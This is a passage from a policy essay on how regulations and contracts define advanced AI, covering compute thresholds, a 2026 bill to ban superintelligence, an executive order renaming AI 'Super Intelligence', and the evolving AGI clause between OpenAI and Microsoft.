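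|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | The model is probably general-purpose, with exceptions in both directions |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the line |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | A foundation model becomes a frontier model |
| 10²⁶ | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The developer has to join the testing programme |

A more recent bill attaches criminal penalties to a definition based on capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 3 September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The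 definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system. A person who tried could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty".

The bill's definition changes Hawley and Blumenthal's "most" domains to "a broad range" and drops their requirements of autonomy and self-modification. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the ban covers models already on sale, and could cite Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors, who hold that machines already have general intelligence. The defence could call Hendrycks, on whose tests GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Both sides would be reading the bill reasonably, and the Supreme Court's rule against vague laws is meant to prevent such disputes.

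The phrase "easily modified" adds another difficulty. A harness can multiply a model's score without changing its weights, so a developer might break the law with a model that reaches the forbidden level only after a stranger writes better software for it. The bill would create a cabinet-level agency and an expert advisory board, which would presumably have to interpret the definition. Their interpretation would help developers if the agency published its rules before anyone faced prosecution. The bill would pause advanced AI development until the agency had published them.

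### A new name for the old definition

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14434 applies to correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

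The order defines Super Intelligence as everything that section 9401(3) of title 15 already defines as artificial intelligence. That definition is the OECD's sentence from 2019. Bostrom had reserved "superintelligence" for an intellect far above the human level. Trump called the new name "a much more accurate term", but it covers both GPT-6 Astra and any spam filter that meets the definition, so it doesn't indicate how capable either system is.

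In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both names in use two months later. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would not use the new term unless it meant a frontier language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu treats the phrase as a threshold, but Trump's order does not set one.

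The order could lead to a substantive change, because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). The draft was due on 28 November, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Only Congress can make the definition law. In the meantime, a company can ignore the new name when working out whether a federal statute applies to it. It may have more trouble with new contracts and guidance because, as Wiley points out, federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and industry standards.

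### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft kept the name "AGI" in their agreement for almost seven years while changing what would count as reaching it, whereas the executive order changed a name and kept the definition. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the changes through the companies' announcements.

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. If AGI arrived, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's later technology. According to OpenAI's website, OpenAI's board would decide whether AGI had arrived.

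The charter was written as a mission statement, and its definition works well enough for that purpose but is hard to use in a contract. Chollet would object that it measures skill and ignores how the system acquired it, but the companies had a more practical problem, since the definition doesn't specify how to measure "most". In an economy with 60 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 40 surgeons who earn $200,000 each, a machine that outperforms all the clerks and none of the surgeons outperforms people in 60% of the jobs. Those jobs account for only 18% of the pay. The machine is therefore an AGI if "most" is measured by jobs, but not if it is measured by pay.

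The value of work also changes once machines can do it. If the machine does the clerks' work for almost nothing, the market price of that work collapses, and the work makes up an even smaller share of all economically valuable work. The system could then get further from meeting the definition by doing some jobs well.

OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in all these choices, because OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft could gain by delaying the declaration. Hanna and Bender argue that a vague definition suits the companies that use it, but this one also left Microsoft at risk of OpenAI's board deciding alone whether AGI had been achieved.

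A 2023 agreement replaced the one-sentence definition with a profit threshold. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, that total was about $100 billion.

Defining AGI by profit makes sense for the contract's purpose, because investors accept that their rights will end if they can expect their money first. As a definition of AGI, it fails Carnap's requirement of similarity almost as badly as the 100-metre race fails as a definition of intelligence. Profit depends on prices, competitors and the cost of chips as well as on what a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or give a fully general system away and earn nothing.

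The $100 billion figure still required judgement, because the reported wording refers to a system's ability to generate the profits, rather than to profits already made, which accountants could add up. Judging that ability means forecasting markets, and OpenAI and Microsoft might disagree about the forecast as much as they did about "most".

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Revenue-sharing payments would continue until verification, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

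The panel removed the most obvious conflict of interest, since OpenAI was no longer the only judge of its own claim. But a panel still needs a standard, and the companies' announcement did not include one. Experts who leaned towards Agüera y Arcas's view of language models could have verified a declaration that experts closer to Bach's view would have rejected. The panel could also act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it could reject a premature claim but could do nothing if OpenAI made no claim.

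The same agreement used computation where the companies needed a limit that engineers could check. It let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build an AGI before the official declaration, it had to stay within a set amount of computation, well above what training runs used at the time. The EU had used computation in the same way, on a larger scale, for "significant generality".

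OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the procedure for recognising it had not changed. On 27 April, they announced new terms that no longer depended on either. Microsoft's licence for models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in force.

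A date and a cap meet Schuett's requirements of precision and practicability better than any description of intelligence could. The clause was meant to tie the companies' rights to what the technology can do, and they gave up that link. The trade suited two companies dividing revenue. When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI was here, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stayed the same. A legislature that wants to control dangerous systems cannot make the same trade, because a fixed expiry date does not depend on whether the danger has arrived.
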